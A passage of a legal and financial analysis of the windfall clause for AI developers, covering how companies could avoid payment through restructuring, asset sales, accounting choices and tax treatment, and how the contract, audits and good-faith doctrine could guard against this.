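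A group can also put a new parent company above the signatory. Companies have used this move, called an inversion, to cut their taxes, but a group can also do it without trying to avoid anything. In 2015 Google's shareholders became shareholders of a new parent, Alphabet, without a vote, and in 2016 Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, a sister company of Google. If Google had signed a windfall clause in 2014, the clause would have covered the car project only until 2016.

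### Paying shareholders first

Paying dividends doesn't reduce what a signatory owes, because a company calculates its profit before it pays them. A signatory that earns 2% of GWP and gives all of it to shareholders still owes 0.209% of GWP, but it might have no money left when the payment falls due.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that this would be illegal in Delaware. A company there may pay dividends only out of its surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities and stated capital, and a binding debt under the clause is a liability. They note a small exception for "nimble dividends", which a company without a surplus can pay out of its profits for the current or previous year, and suggest that the contract put the recipient ahead of these dividends. In England a company may pay dividends only out of accumulated profits, and *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that a developer could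 not pay its shareholders before meeting its obligations.

That conclusion is too strong for both countries. The rules protect a debt once the company has to record it, but a payment on next year's windfall is not a liability this year. A developer that expected a windfall could borrow heavily against it and pay the loan out to shareholders. Delaware's surplus test would do little to stop this because directors may value assets at their current worth. In *Klang v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers* (1997), a supermarket company bought back a large block of its shares although its liabilities exceeded its assets on the balance sheet. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because the directors had reasonably found that the business was worth more than the books showed. The directors of an AI developer on the verge of a windfall could easily make the same finding.

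Share buybacks, as in *Klang*, raise the same problem as dividends because they take cash out of the company without reducing its profit. They matter more if the clause uses stock-market value as its trigger, since buying back shares usually lowers a company's total value. The contract can guard against both by requiring the signatory to estimate what it owes each quarter and set the money aside before paying shareholders.

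A reader of Bridge's introductory post suggested that the company could do more harm by buying assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. Suppose it pays $300 billion for patents worth $10 billion and later writes off the other $290 billion as a loss. Its profit falls by $290 billion, so if it is in the 20% band, it owes $58 billion less under the clause. An ordinary dividend of $290 billion would not have reduced what it owed. Bridge replied that shareholders rarely own anything worth 0.1% of world output, so a purchase that large would clearly be in bad faith. He is probably right about a single purchase, but a hundred smaller ones would be harder to spot. The clause should require fair prices in all dealings with shareholders and add any excess back to profit.

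### Whether selling the technology helps shareholders

A signatory might sell its best AI system to a company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the signatory's shareholders would gain nothing from this. In their example, a signatory has an asset worth $*X* trillion and would owe two-thirds of that under the clause. (The fraction is only illustrative, since their own windfall function never reaches even half.) The sale price counts as profit, so the signatory owes the same share of it. Shareholders therefore lose from any sale below $*X* trillion, and directors who agreed to one would breach their duties. At $*X* trillion or more, the recipient of the windfall payments gets at least as much as it would have without the sale.

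The argument is strong when everyone knows what the asset is worth. Suppose the asset will earn 2% of GWP every year, starting next year. With a 10% discount rate and constant world output, it is worth 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20% of one year's GWP. If the signatory keeps the asset, its payments of 0.209% of GWP a year have a present value of 2.09%. If it sells the asset for 20% of GWP, it receives the whole price in one year, which takes it into the 50% band, and it owes 6.809% of GWP. Shareholders would break even only at a price of about 29.4% of GWP, 47% more than the asset is worth.

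The result changes when the windfall is still uncertain. The table below covers the same asset at different chances of success, assuming it is worthless if it fails. The buyer pays its expected value, the whole price counts as profit, and the seller has no other profit that year.

| Chance of success | Fair price | Owed if the signatory sells | Expected cost of the clause if it keeps the asset |
|---|---|---|---|
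| 100% | $22 trillion | $7.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 10% | $2.2 trillion | $230 billion | $230 billion |
| 1% | $220 billion | $1.1 billion | $23 billion |
| 0.1% | $22 billion | nothing | $2.3 billion |

At a 1% chance, selling saves about $22 billion. Any price between roughly $198 billion and $220 billion would leave both the buyer and the seller's shareholders better off, at the recipient's expense. The directors could accept without breaching their duties. They would have a good business reason to sell, and nobody would need to lie about the asset's value. O'Keefe and colleagues' claim is therefore weakest in the early years, when they most want firms to sign.

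Deals of this size already happen. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay Groq, an AI chip startup, $20 billion for a license to its technology. Groq's chief executive and his team joined Nvidia, while Groq continued as a separate company, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). Investors had earlier valued Groq at close to $7 billion. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that the deal seemed designed to avoid antitrust review.

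If Groq had signed a windfall clause, it would still be a signatory today, but many of the people who could have earned the windfall would work for Nvidia. The $20 billion deal is about 0.02% of gross world product, so Groq would have owed nothing on it. A clause that applied only when the signatory merged or sold its assets would not have covered the deal, because Groq did neither. A rule about exclusive licenses would not have covered it either, because Nvidia's license is non-exclusive.

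An exclusive license that runs for many years allows another kind of avoidance. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes a hypothetical three-way contract in which the buyer pays the signatory regular sums just below the trigger and pays the rest directly to the signatory's shareholders. If an asset brings in 2% of GWP a year, and the signatory and its shareholders each receive half, the signatory owes 0.009% of GWP instead of 0.209%. That saves $220 billion a year, which the buyer and the shareholders can split.

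### Swapping a business for the buyer's shares

O'Keefe and colleagues assume that shareholders benefit from a sale only through the price the company receives. The reader who wrote to Bridge gave a counterexample, which Bridge has since used himself. A well-informed shareholder of company A believes that one of A's units has a 30% chance of triggering the clause soon, but few others think so. The shareholder pushes A to sell the unit to company B, which has no windfall clause, in return for shares in B. A then passes those shares to its own shareholders.

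A's shareholders don't need a high price because they now own part of the buyer. Suppose B is worth $100 billion and both companies value the unit at the same amount. A's shareholders then receive half of the enlarged B. Even if the whole price counts as profit, it is below 0.1% of GWP, so A owes nothing. If the unit turns out to be worth $2 trillion, B is worth $2.1 trillion, and the clause doesn't apply to the shareholders' $1.05 trillion half.

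A's shareholders have given almost half of the unit's value to B's other owners, far more than the clause would have taken. The swap therefore makes little sense with a large, independent buyer. It makes much more sense if B is tiny, or if A's shareholders already own most of it, because then they keep nearly all of the unit's value.

Company A can get a similar result through a spin-off, in which it hands the unit to its shareholders as a new company. Under American accounting rules, a company generally records no gain when it distributes a business to its shareholders in proportion to their holdings. International standards usually require the company to record a gain based on the business's market value, unless the same party controls the business before and after. The same spin-off could therefore count toward the trigger for a company that reports under international rules but not for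 one that uses American rules.

To win damages over the share swap, the recipient might have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the transfer and that this value was enough to trigger the clause. A judge may be skeptical that one business unit will soon earn more than 1% of world output. Getting the unit back would be harder still if B bought it honestly, because courts protect honest buyers.

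### How far good faith fills the gaps

No drafter can foresee every scheme, so O'Keefe and colleagues also rely on the duty of good faith. American law implies this duty into every contract, according to section 205 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. A company that stripped itself of assets to avoid paying would have trouble arguing that it had performed in good faith.

Delaware courts apply the duty sparingly, however. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton bought back retired executives' shares shortly before it sold a large part of its business. The retirees would have received far more if the firm had waited, but the contract allowed the buyback at that time. The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the firm had no implied duty to wait. A signatory whose contract did not mention spin-offs would surely cite that case.

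English courts are more hostile to duties of good faith and rarely imply one into a commercial contract. The parties can write one in, but judges may read it narrowly. In *Compass v Mid Essex* (2013), a dispute over hospital catering, the Court of Appeal confined such a clause to two parts of the contract. High Court judges later read these clauses more broadly. In *Unwin v Bond* (2020), the court held that a good-faith clause required the parties to be honest, stay faithful to their common purpose, deal openly, consider each other's interests and not use their contractual powers for ulterior ends.

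The most encouraging English case for a recipient is *Berkeley v Pullen* (2007), where the court used a good-faith clause to stop a landowner from selling early and depriving the other party of its commission. A developer that sold its technology just before the windfall would be doing much the same thing. *England & Wales & Windfalls* cautions that a court might treat a windfall clause differently, because it creates a long series of payments and the case involved only one.

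The Court of Appeal narrowed the duty of good faith in *Re Compound Photonics* (October 2022), which *England & Wales & Windfalls* does not discuss. The investors had promised to act in good faith and then forced out directors. The trial judge found a breach by applying a list of duties like the one in *Unwin*, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. It held that the core of the duty is honesty. The duty may also forbid conduct that honest people would find commercially unacceptable, but anything more depends on the particular contract. That ruling binds the High Court, so a recipient can no longer count on *Unwin*'s longer list. An open sale at a fair price to a buyer not bound by the pledge would probably satisfy a duty that mainly requires honesty.

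*England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests that an English developer could choose Canadian law to govern the contract, because Canada's Supreme Court has recognized good faith as a general principle of contract law since *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014). This would help more against secret maneuvers than against a sale the developer announced in advance, since the main duty in *Bhasin* is also one of honesty.

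### What the contract should say

Because good faith is uncertain, the contract itself has to provide most of the protection. It should open with a statement of its purpose, such as sharing any windfall from technology that the group develops, whichever company earns it. In England such a statement doesn't bind the parties by itself, but judges use it to interpret the terms that do. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends adding a general duty of good faith and specific duties for the most likely schemes, such as the sale or licensing of AI systems.

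These duties should not depend on the signatory's motives. In *Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq* (2015), the buyer of a business had agreed to pay extra if revenue reached a target, and promised not to divert revenue "with the intent of reducing" that payment. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the sellers had to prove the buyer acted at least partly for that purpose, not just that it knew its decisions would reduce the payment. A windfall clause would be easier to enforce if it counted the proceeds of a transfer as profit whatever the reason for the transfer, including anything the recipient paid directly to the signatory's shareholders.

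The signatory should also notify the recipient before it transfers important technology, because the recipient may be unable to undo a sale it learns of afterward. *England & Wales & Windfalls* gives the example of one day's notice before the developer grants rights in its technology in return for shares. Thirty days would be more useful, since one day leaves the recipient very little time to go to court. Developers will be reluctant to agree because notice could reveal a secret merger, so the recipient would have to accept strict confidentiality.

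A successor clause would go further than a notice requirement by forbidding the signatory to transfer its core technology or accept a new parent unless the buyer or parent also signs the pledge. Shareholders would then do no better by selling early than by keeping the asset, because a buyer bound by the pledge would pay less for it, about $197 billion instead of $220 billion in the earlier example.

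To cover a deal like Groq's, the clause would have to include non-exclusive licenses, but every business customer of an AI developer has some kind of license. One workable test to tell such deals from ordinary sales would be whether the other side receives the model itself or the designs needed to build it, or hires more than a set share of the research staff within a year. The clause could not stop employees from leaving, but it could require the signatory to pay the recipient a fixed percentage of whatever the new employer pays for the deal. A 10% rate would roughly match the expected cost of the clause in the table of sale prices.

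The successor clause is also the term a developer is most likely to refuse. If xAI had been bound by the pledge, SpaceX would have had to put its rocket and satellite internet businesses under it to buy xAI, and might have abandoned the deal. Limiting a buyer's pledge to profits from the acquired technology would make such deals easier. But within a few years the buyer may have retrained the models and built them into all its products, and no one could tell which profits came from the technology it bought.

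## How profit is measured and checked

A windfall clause relies on a profit figure produced by the signatory's own accountants. O'Keefe and colleagues would take profit before income tax from the firm's financial statements and gross world product from a designated body such as the World Bank. Both figures are public for a listed company, so anyone can calculate its profit as a share of gross world product. But accounting rules leave managers with choices, some of which change a large company's reported profit by tens of billions of dollars.

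### Firms already above the first threshold

The 1% rate starts when profit reaches 0.1% of gross world product. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco had profits that high. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.35 trillion, so the threshold is $118.35 billion. At least three technology companies have now passed it, according to Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) and Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026).

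| Company and period | Profit before tax | Share of 2025 GWP | Would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $165.9 billion | 0.140% | $476 million |
| Alphabet, year to December 2025 | $158.8 billion | 0.134% | $405 million |
| Apple, nine months to June 2026 | $123.1 billion | 0.104% | $48 million so far |

Alphabet would owe nothing on its first $118.35 billion and 1% of the remaining $40.5 billion, or about a quarter of one percent of its profit. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that developers use to train AI, has very probably passed that threshold too. None of these firms is close to a windfall. Microsoft would have to earn seven times as much to reach the 20% band.

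Managers cannot influence GWP, but the contract has to specify how it is measured. The IMF (2025) estimated world output in 2025 at $117.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $209.0 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Using purchasing power parity, the threshold would be $209 billion, and none of the three companies would owe anything.

Statisticians also revise their figures. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2025) gave $110.98 trillion for 2024, and by June 2026 the bank had raised that to $111.67 trillion. The change would have cut Alphabet's payment for 2024 from $88 million to $81 million, and the payment of a firm in the 20% band by $1.3 billion. A contract can deal with this by naming one data series and a date after which revisions no longer count. It also has to specify which year's GWP applies to a company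 like Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June.

### Research spending and the life of a server

American rules generally require a company to deduct research spending from profit immediately. Microsoft counts the cost of training AI models as research. It also deducts the cost of developing software for sale until the product is technologically feasible, which usually happens shortly before release. International accounting standards require companies to deduct research spending immediately too, but a company must record development spending as an asset, and deduct it gradually, once it can show that the product will work and will probably make money.

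If a developer spent $30 billion training a model and its accounts spread that cost evenly over three years, its first-year profit would be $20 billion higher than under American rules, which would deduct the full cost in the first year. Even companies from the same country can use different rules. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba reports under American rules and Tencent under international ones. Two signatories with the same business could therefore owe different amounts.

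Data-center equipment gives managers more discretion over reported profit. Accountants spread the price of a server over the years they expect it to last, a method called depreciation. Microsoft assumes that its servers and network equipment last two to six years, and it spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment of all kinds in the year to June 2026. Suppose a signatory buys $120 billion of servers on the first day of its financial year and would earn $200 billion that year before deducting their cost.

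| | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation in the first year | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Profit before tax | $180 billion | $160 billion |
| Owed, at 2025 GWP | $617 million | $417 million |

The shorter life cuts the year's profit by $20 billion and the payment by $200 million, although the firm has the same customers and cash. Either choice can be reasonable. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five.

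Over six years both methods deduct the same $120 billion, so a signatory that stays in one band gains little except delay. It gains much more by moving costs into a year with a higher rate. If the firm chooses six years and a windfall arrives after three, half the cost of the servers, $60 billion, is still on its books. Declaring the servers obsolete then lets it deduct all $60 billion at a marginal rate of 20%, which saves $12 billion. Deducting that $60 billion earlier, in the 1% band, would have saved only $600 million. An auditor might well approve the write-off, because the technology behind the windfall could have made the servers obsolete.

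Averaging profit over several years would make this trick less effective, but the recipient would lose more money from the averaging than from the trick. A firm that earns 3% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next two owes 0.409% of GWP under the annual schedule. If the clause used the three-year average of 1%, the firm would owe 0.009% of GWP a year, or 0.027% over the three years.

A better solution is to specify the accounting methods in the contract. Lenders often do this in loan agreements so that a borrower cannot meet its targets by changing its accounting. The clause could set a range of useful lives for each kind of equipment and assign any early write-off to the years in which the firm used the equipment. The list of equipment would need updating, since nobody knows what a developer will buy in twenty years.

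### Pay in shares and gains on investments

Both sets of rules treat shares given to employees as a cost, although the company pays no cash for them. This cost was $12.4 billion at Microsoft in the year to June 2026 and $25.0 billion at Alphabet in 2025. Companies often publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves it out. If the clause also left it out, Alphabet would owe $654 million instead of $405 million.

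Deducting share pay from profit seems fairer than excluding it, because without shares employees would want more cash. But a founder who controls the board could use share pay to take part of a windfall. An award of $100 billion in shares that vests within the year reduces profit by $100 billion, so a signatory in the 20% band would owe $20 billion less. The clause could disallow deductions for awards to controlling shareholders above a set amount.

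Investments distort the current accounts more than anything else does. Alphabet's operating profit in 2025 was $129.0 billion, almost $30 billion below its profit before tax. Most of the difference was a $24.6 billion gain on securities. Under American rules, a company that holds shares in an unlisted firm can value them at what it paid until someone pays a new price for similar shares. It must then revalue its own. A startup's funding round can therefore raise its investors' profits without bringing them any cash. If the clause used operating profit, Alphabet would owe $107 million.

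Microsoft's stake in OpenAI added a net $6.5 billion to Microsoft's profit in the year to June 2026, but reduced it by $4.8 billion the year before. Most of the gain came about because OpenAI reorganized and took in other investors' money, which left Microsoft with a smaller share of a company with more assets. The amounts can also change quickly. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* (2026) reports gains of $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic in a single quarter.

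International accounting rules let a company that buys shares as a long-term holding choose, at the time of purchase, to exclude all later gains on them from profit. A signatory that made this choice could own a large minority stake in a successful AI developer and never report the gain as profit. A clause that ignored investment gains altogether would also leave that gain uncounted. The clause could instead count a gain when the signatory sells the shares or distributes them to its own shareholders, which is also when somebody receives something of value.

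### All profit or only profit from AI

O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule counts profit from every source. A board might reasonably object that the clause is about AI, while Apple, for example, earns most of its money from phones. The objection has some merit in the band where firms owe 1%, which firms have now reached largely without AI. It is much weaker for profits above 1% of GWP, which no company has ever earned and for which AI is by far the most likely cause.

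Counting only AI profit would require a figure that companies do not report. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* divides the company's 2025 operating profit as follows.

| Part of Alphabet | Operating profit or loss, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google Services (search, YouTube, devices) | $139.4 billion |
| Google Cloud | $13.9 billion |
| Other Bets (newer ventures) | –$7.5 billion |
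| Alphabet-level activities | –$16.8 billion |

AI contributes to all four lines. It ranks search results and chooses advertisements, cloud customers rent it, and Alphabet includes the shared cost of developing its general models in the last line. No accounting record shows how much of the $139.4 billion Google would have earned without AI, so someone would have to decide. Microsoft's chief executive said in the spring of 2026 that its AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $37 billion, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), but the company did not say what that revenue cost to earn.

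The profit counted under an AI-only clause would also depend on internal prices. If Google's search business paid its AI laboratory $10 billion a year for models, the laboratory might show a loss, while at $50 billion it would show a large profit. The group's consolidated profit would be the same either way, so its auditors have little reason to check whether the internal price is fair. Counting all of the group's profit avoids the problem. If a signatory insists on an exception, the safest business to exclude is one that already has separate accounts and sells little to the rest of the group, such as a rocket company.

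### Triggers other than profit

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest market value and payouts to shareholders as alternatives to profit, and revenue is another candidate. Managers can lower all of them, by different means.

| Trigger | An easy way to lower it | Can payment fall due when the firm has no cash? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Move costs into high-rate years | Yes, if the profit is an unsold investment or has gone into new data centers |
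| Revenue | Sell through a partner and report only a commission | Yes, even when the firm makes a loss |
| Market value | Buy back shares or spin off a business | Yes, because investors pay for expected profits |
| Payouts to shareholders | Keep the money in the company | Rarely, unless the firm borrowed to make the payout |

Measuring revenue instead of profit avoids estimates about research and how long servers will last, but revenue still depends on whether a company reports the full price customers pay or only its own share. Alphabet generally reports the full amount that advertisers pay for ads on partners' websites, but only its fee when someone buys an app from its store. A signatory could lower its reported revenue by switching from the first kind of arrangement to the second.

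A revenue trigger also leaves out costs. A payment of 5% of revenue would take about 13% of Alphabet's profit before tax. The same rate would have more than doubled Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026. A very high revenue trigger would spare young companies but could still hurt a huge business with thin margins.

Market value reflects what investors expect, so a payment could fall due years before the profit arrives, or even if it never arrives. The contract would also have to specify whether a company that stays above the trigger pays once or every year. A private company has no daily market price, only the price set in its last funding round. The company negotiates that price with a few investors and can postpone the next round.

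A payout trigger has the opposite weakness. O'Keefe and colleagues' version would cap the dividends on each share and give the recipient whatever the company would have paid above the cap. The company would nearly always have the money when the payment fell due, but shareholders can get rich without dividends. In 2023 Alphabet earned $85.7 billion before tax, paid no dividend and spent $61.5 billion buying back shares. The trigger therefore has to include buybacks, and even then a company could reinvest everything and owe nothing while its share price rises.

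Profit remains the best basis for the amount owed, because it measures success directly and auditors already examine it. The risk that a profitable firm lacks the cash to pay looks manageable. Microsoft's operations brought in $182.9 billion in cash in its last financial year. After spending on property and equipment, it had $67.0 billion left, equal to 40% of its profit before tax. A firm with the same ratio of remaining cash to profit that earned 2% of GWP could pay, because it would owe about 10% of its profit. If a developer couldn't pay because it was putting all its cash into data centers, the clause could let it defer payment with interest, on condition that it pays no dividends and buys back no shares in the meantime.

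### The trigger that Microsoft and OpenAI abandoned

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried a trigger based on technology. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Simon Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

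That definition gives a judge very little to measure. According to documents that The Information reported in December 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test included a number, but it still relied on a forecast of what the systems could earn, and the parties might have disagreed about that forecast as easily as about the word "intelligence". Even a firm that earned the whole $100 billion in one year would fall below a windfall clause's threshold of 0.1% of GWP and would owe nothing.

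In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law, cited leaked reports that the share was around 20%. In March 2026 it criticized the panel as a private mechanism "with no public accountability", ruling on a term that even OpenAI's chief executive had called not very useful.

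The panel lost its purpose the next month. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, and its license to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive and runs through 2032. Willison reads the new terms as the end of the AGI clause, and the wording supports that reading. There is no public sign that a panel ever considered a claim.

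The companies had several reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the episode doesn't prove that a technological trigger can't work. But two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake chose a date, a percentage and a cap over an event that experts had to recognize. OpenAI stood to save money by claiming a breakthrough early, whereas a signatory to a windfall clause would save money by denying one for as long as it could.

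Even the simpler terms are hard for an outsider to check. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, but that sum combines the revenue share with OpenAI's purchases of cloud services. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that another $10 billion followed in a single quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and that the breakdown remains unclear. Microsoft's April announcement gives neither the percentage of the revenue share nor its cap.

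### Who would check the figures

Every large listed company already pays an outside auditor. Ernst & Young, which has audited Alphabet since 1999, certified that Alphabet's 2025 accounts were fair "in all material respects" under American rules. The firm tests a sample of the records and looks for errors large enough to matter to investors. By a common rule of thumb, that means errors of about 5% of profit before tax, or $7.9 billion for Alphabet. In the 1% band, an error that large would change the payment by $79 million. For a signatory with $2 trillion of profit, a 5% error would be $100 billion and would change the payment by $20 billion.

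Auditors accept a range of reasonable estimates, and a company bound by a windfall clause would prefer the one that gave the lowest profit. Ernst & Young identified Alphabet's lawsuits as especially difficult to judge. Alphabet had set aside $15.6 billion for fines and settlements due soon, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is too much.

The recipient probably couldn't sue a careless auditor. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on a company's accounts when buying its shares. The clause should therefore require the auditor to write a separate report on the windfall calculation, addressed to the recipient.

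The recipient also needs its own right to inspect the books. This could be modeled on music and patent licenses, which often allow the licensor to send in an accountant once a year and require the licensee to pay for the visit if it has underpaid by more than a few percent. Under a windfall clause, the accountant should see the working papers behind the developer's estimates of how long its servers will last, the money it sets aside for legal claims, its share awards and its dealings with affiliates. An outside accounting firm bound to secrecy could do the work, so that the recipient would learn the result without seeing the developer's plans. The developer should pay for these inspections in the years before any windfall, when the recipient may have almost no income.

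Disclosure law makes listed companies' profits easier to check. Their chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the accounts, and in the United States they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Microsoft revealed its revenue from OpenAI because American rules require a company to disclose dealings with a business over which it has significant influence. From its 2028 financial year, another rule will require Microsoft to break down its costs in more detail, including depreciation and employees' pay. But these duties end if the law drops them or the company delists, so the contract should impose the same reporting duties.

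When the two sides still disagree, an independent accountant can decide. Buyers and sellers of companies often use this method when part of the price depends on later results. In *Jones v Sherwood* (1992), the price of some shares depended on a company's sales, and an accounting firm had determined the sales figure. The English Court of Appeal refused to reopen it because the firm had done what it was appointed to do under the contract.

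The contract has to define carefully what the expert may decide. In *Chicago Bridge v. Westinghouse* (2017), the buyer of a nuclear construction business claimed about $2 billion under a price-adjustment clause, arguing that the seller's earlier accounts had broken accounting rules. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the independent auditor could not decide whether they had, and could assess only changes in the business since the deal, using the same accounting methods as before. A recipient that wants the expert to be able to reject the signatory's accounting methods has to write that power into the clause.

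### Listed, private and state-owned developers

A private developer in the United States generally doesn't have to publish accounts or even have them audited. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances as a private company has come from Microsoft's filings and from leaks, such as the internal forecast of a $14 billion loss in 2026 that The IPKat mentions. A British private company has to file accounts on a public register, but often does so many months after the year ends. The contract therefore has to require a private signatory to prepare audited accounts and show them to the recipient. This is feasible, since banks and large investors routinely demand both.

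State-owned developers are the hardest to check. Some state-owned companies, such as Saudi Aramco, publish audited accounts because they have outside shareholders. But a government that owns an AI developer can shift its profit to other state companies by having it supply them with AI at low prices. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a signatory that isn't a for-profit company would need a measure other than profit. One candidate is the market price of the services it supplies, although an expert would have to estimate that.

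Access to the records may also depend on the developer's government. Chinese law restricts the transfer of audit papers abroad, and Beijing agreed to inspections in 2022 only because American regulators were preparing to remove Alibaba and other Chinese companies from US exchanges. A recipient would have no comparable threat to make. It could ask the developer to deposit copies of its records each year with an accounting firm in a third country, but a Chinese developer would probably need its government's permission to do so.

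## How the pledge fits with national taxes

A signatory pays tax on the same profit that the windfall clause counts, often to dozens of governments. The pledge can't release it from any of those taxes, because a contract binds only the parties that agree to it and no government is a party to a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract "cannot supersede taxation" and say they don't want the clause to stop a state from taxing a windfall.

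### Where the profit was earned

A country generally taxes companies based there and foreign companies with an office, factory or other fixed place of business there. When a group operates in several countries, the tax authorities have to decide how much profit each of its companies earned. That depends largely on the prices the companies charge each other.

Suppose a customer in France pays $100 for an AI service. An Irish subsidiary collects the money, spends $30 on running the service and pays its American parent a fee for the use of the model. The fee determines how the two companies split the remaining $70. If it is $60, the parent earns $60 and the subsidiary earns $10, and a fee of $10 reverses those amounts. France may collect no income tax in either case. Tax authorities are supposed to use the price two unrelated companies would have agreed on, but hardly anyone sells an advanced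 model outright, so there is little to compare the fee with.

The group's total profit is $70 whatever the fee. A windfall clause that counts worldwide profit can therefore be applied without deciding where the profit arose, the question that most divides tax authorities.

### Why moving profit abroad still matters

Shifting profit to a low-tax country doesn't change what a signatory owes under the clause, because the clause counts profit before income tax. But it can make the money harder to reach. If the parent owes $20 billion and the group's cash is in a foreign subsidiary, the subsidiary first has to pay the parent a dividend. China, for example, can tax a dividend paid to a foreign parent at 10%. A Chinese subsidiary would have to pay out about $22.2 billion for the parent to receive $20 billion, and Chinese exchange controls could delay the transfer.

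The group may also lose tax relief on the payment. A deductible $20 gift saves a company $4.20 in tax if its rate is 21%, $3 if the rate is 15%, and nothing in a country without a corporate tax. A signatory still keeps more of its profit in a low-tax country, but it bears more of the pledge's cost.

A parent can also lose tax relief if it has little taxable profit in its home country. Britain, for example, exempts most dividends that British companies receive from foreign subsidiaries. If a British parent owed $20 billion under the pledge but its group had only $5 billion of taxable profit in Britain, it could deduct $5 billion. It would get no relief on the other $15 billion, because British companies can't carry unused relief for donations forward to later years.

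### What the firm keeps from another $100

O'Keefe and colleagues describe the clause's higher rates as roughly a second layer of corporate tax, but they leave aside whether governments would let the firm deduct its payments. The answer matters to shareholders. If *t* is the tax rate and *w* is the pledge rate, the firm keeps the following amount from another $100 of profit:

- 100 × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *t*) if the payment is deductible
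- 100 × (1 − *w* − *t*) if it isn't

In the 20% band, a firm that pays the 21% federal tax in the United States gives away $20 of every $100 in profit. If it can deduct the gift, it pays $16.80 in tax on the remaining $80 and keeps $63.20. If it can't, it pays $21 in tax and keeps $59. In the 50% band, it keeps $39.50 with the deduction and $29 without it.

American law puts most signatories between these figures. A corporation can deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income. Since 2026 it also gets no deduction for gifts up to the first 1% of that income, under a law Congress passed in 2025, after O'Keefe and colleagues published their paper. A firm that gives more than 10% of its income can therefore deduct at most 9%. Another $100 of profit raises its maximum deduction by $9, so the firm pays tax on the other $91. It can carry the excess gifts forward for five years, but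 this doesn't help a firm that gives more than 10% every year.

The new 1% floor also affects the small early payments. A signatory in the 1% band owes at most 0.9% of its profit, so it gets no deduction if its taxable income is about the same as its profit and it makes no other gifts.

Britain's main corporate tax rate is higher, at 25%, but a company can deduct donations up to the whole of its taxable profit. The table shows what a firm keeps from another $100 under each set of rules, ignoring American state taxes.

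| | Kept in the 20% band | Kept in the 50% band |
|---|---|---|
| United States, fully deductible | $63.20 | $39.50 |
| United States, firm already above the 10% ceiling | $60.89 | $30.89 |
| United States, not deductible | $59.00 | $29.00 |
| Britain, fully deductible | $60.00 | $37.50 |
| Britain, not deductible | $55.00 | $25.00 |

In the 50% band, a British signatory would keep more than an American one above the ceiling, in spite of the higher tax rate.

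Both countries restrict who can receive a deductible gift. In the United States, the recipient must be a charity organized there, so a direct gift to a Swiss foundation doesn't qualify. An American charity can spend the money abroad, but it must control how the money is used and can't simply pass it on to a foreign body. A corporation that gives to a charity organized as a trust can deduct the gift only if the trust uses the money inside the United States. This rule doesn't apply if the charity is itself a corporation. An American signatory would therefore lose its deduction if it gave to a worldwide trust like the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketch, even if the trust were set up in Delaware. They also leave open whether a trust for everyone alive, including rich people, would count as charitable.

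Britain has limited the relief to British charities since April 2024, when charities in the European Union lost it. A British charity can spend abroad if it takes reasonable steps to ensure the money goes to charitable purposes. But a company loses the relief if it gets benefits worth more than £2,500 in return for a large donation. If a recipient promised valuable publicity as consideration, the loss of relief could cost the signatory billions in tax. A deed avoids this risk because it needs no consideration.

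A signatory might try to avoid the American ceiling on charitable deductions by calling its payments a business expense. Tax law allows this when a company expects a commercial return in proportion to its payment to a charity, but not for gifts that merely exceed the ceiling. Directors who signed the clause for goodwill could argue that small payments qualify, but that argument would be hard to make for $200 billion a year.

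### When a tax should replace the pledge

Governments could raise taxes if a windfall arrives. Suppose one imposed a 60% tax on extraordinary profits and allowed no deduction for the pledge. A signatory in the pledge's 50% band would then owe $110 on each further $100 of profit and would be better off earning less. The clause needs some way to reduce the pledge before the combined rate exceeds 100%.

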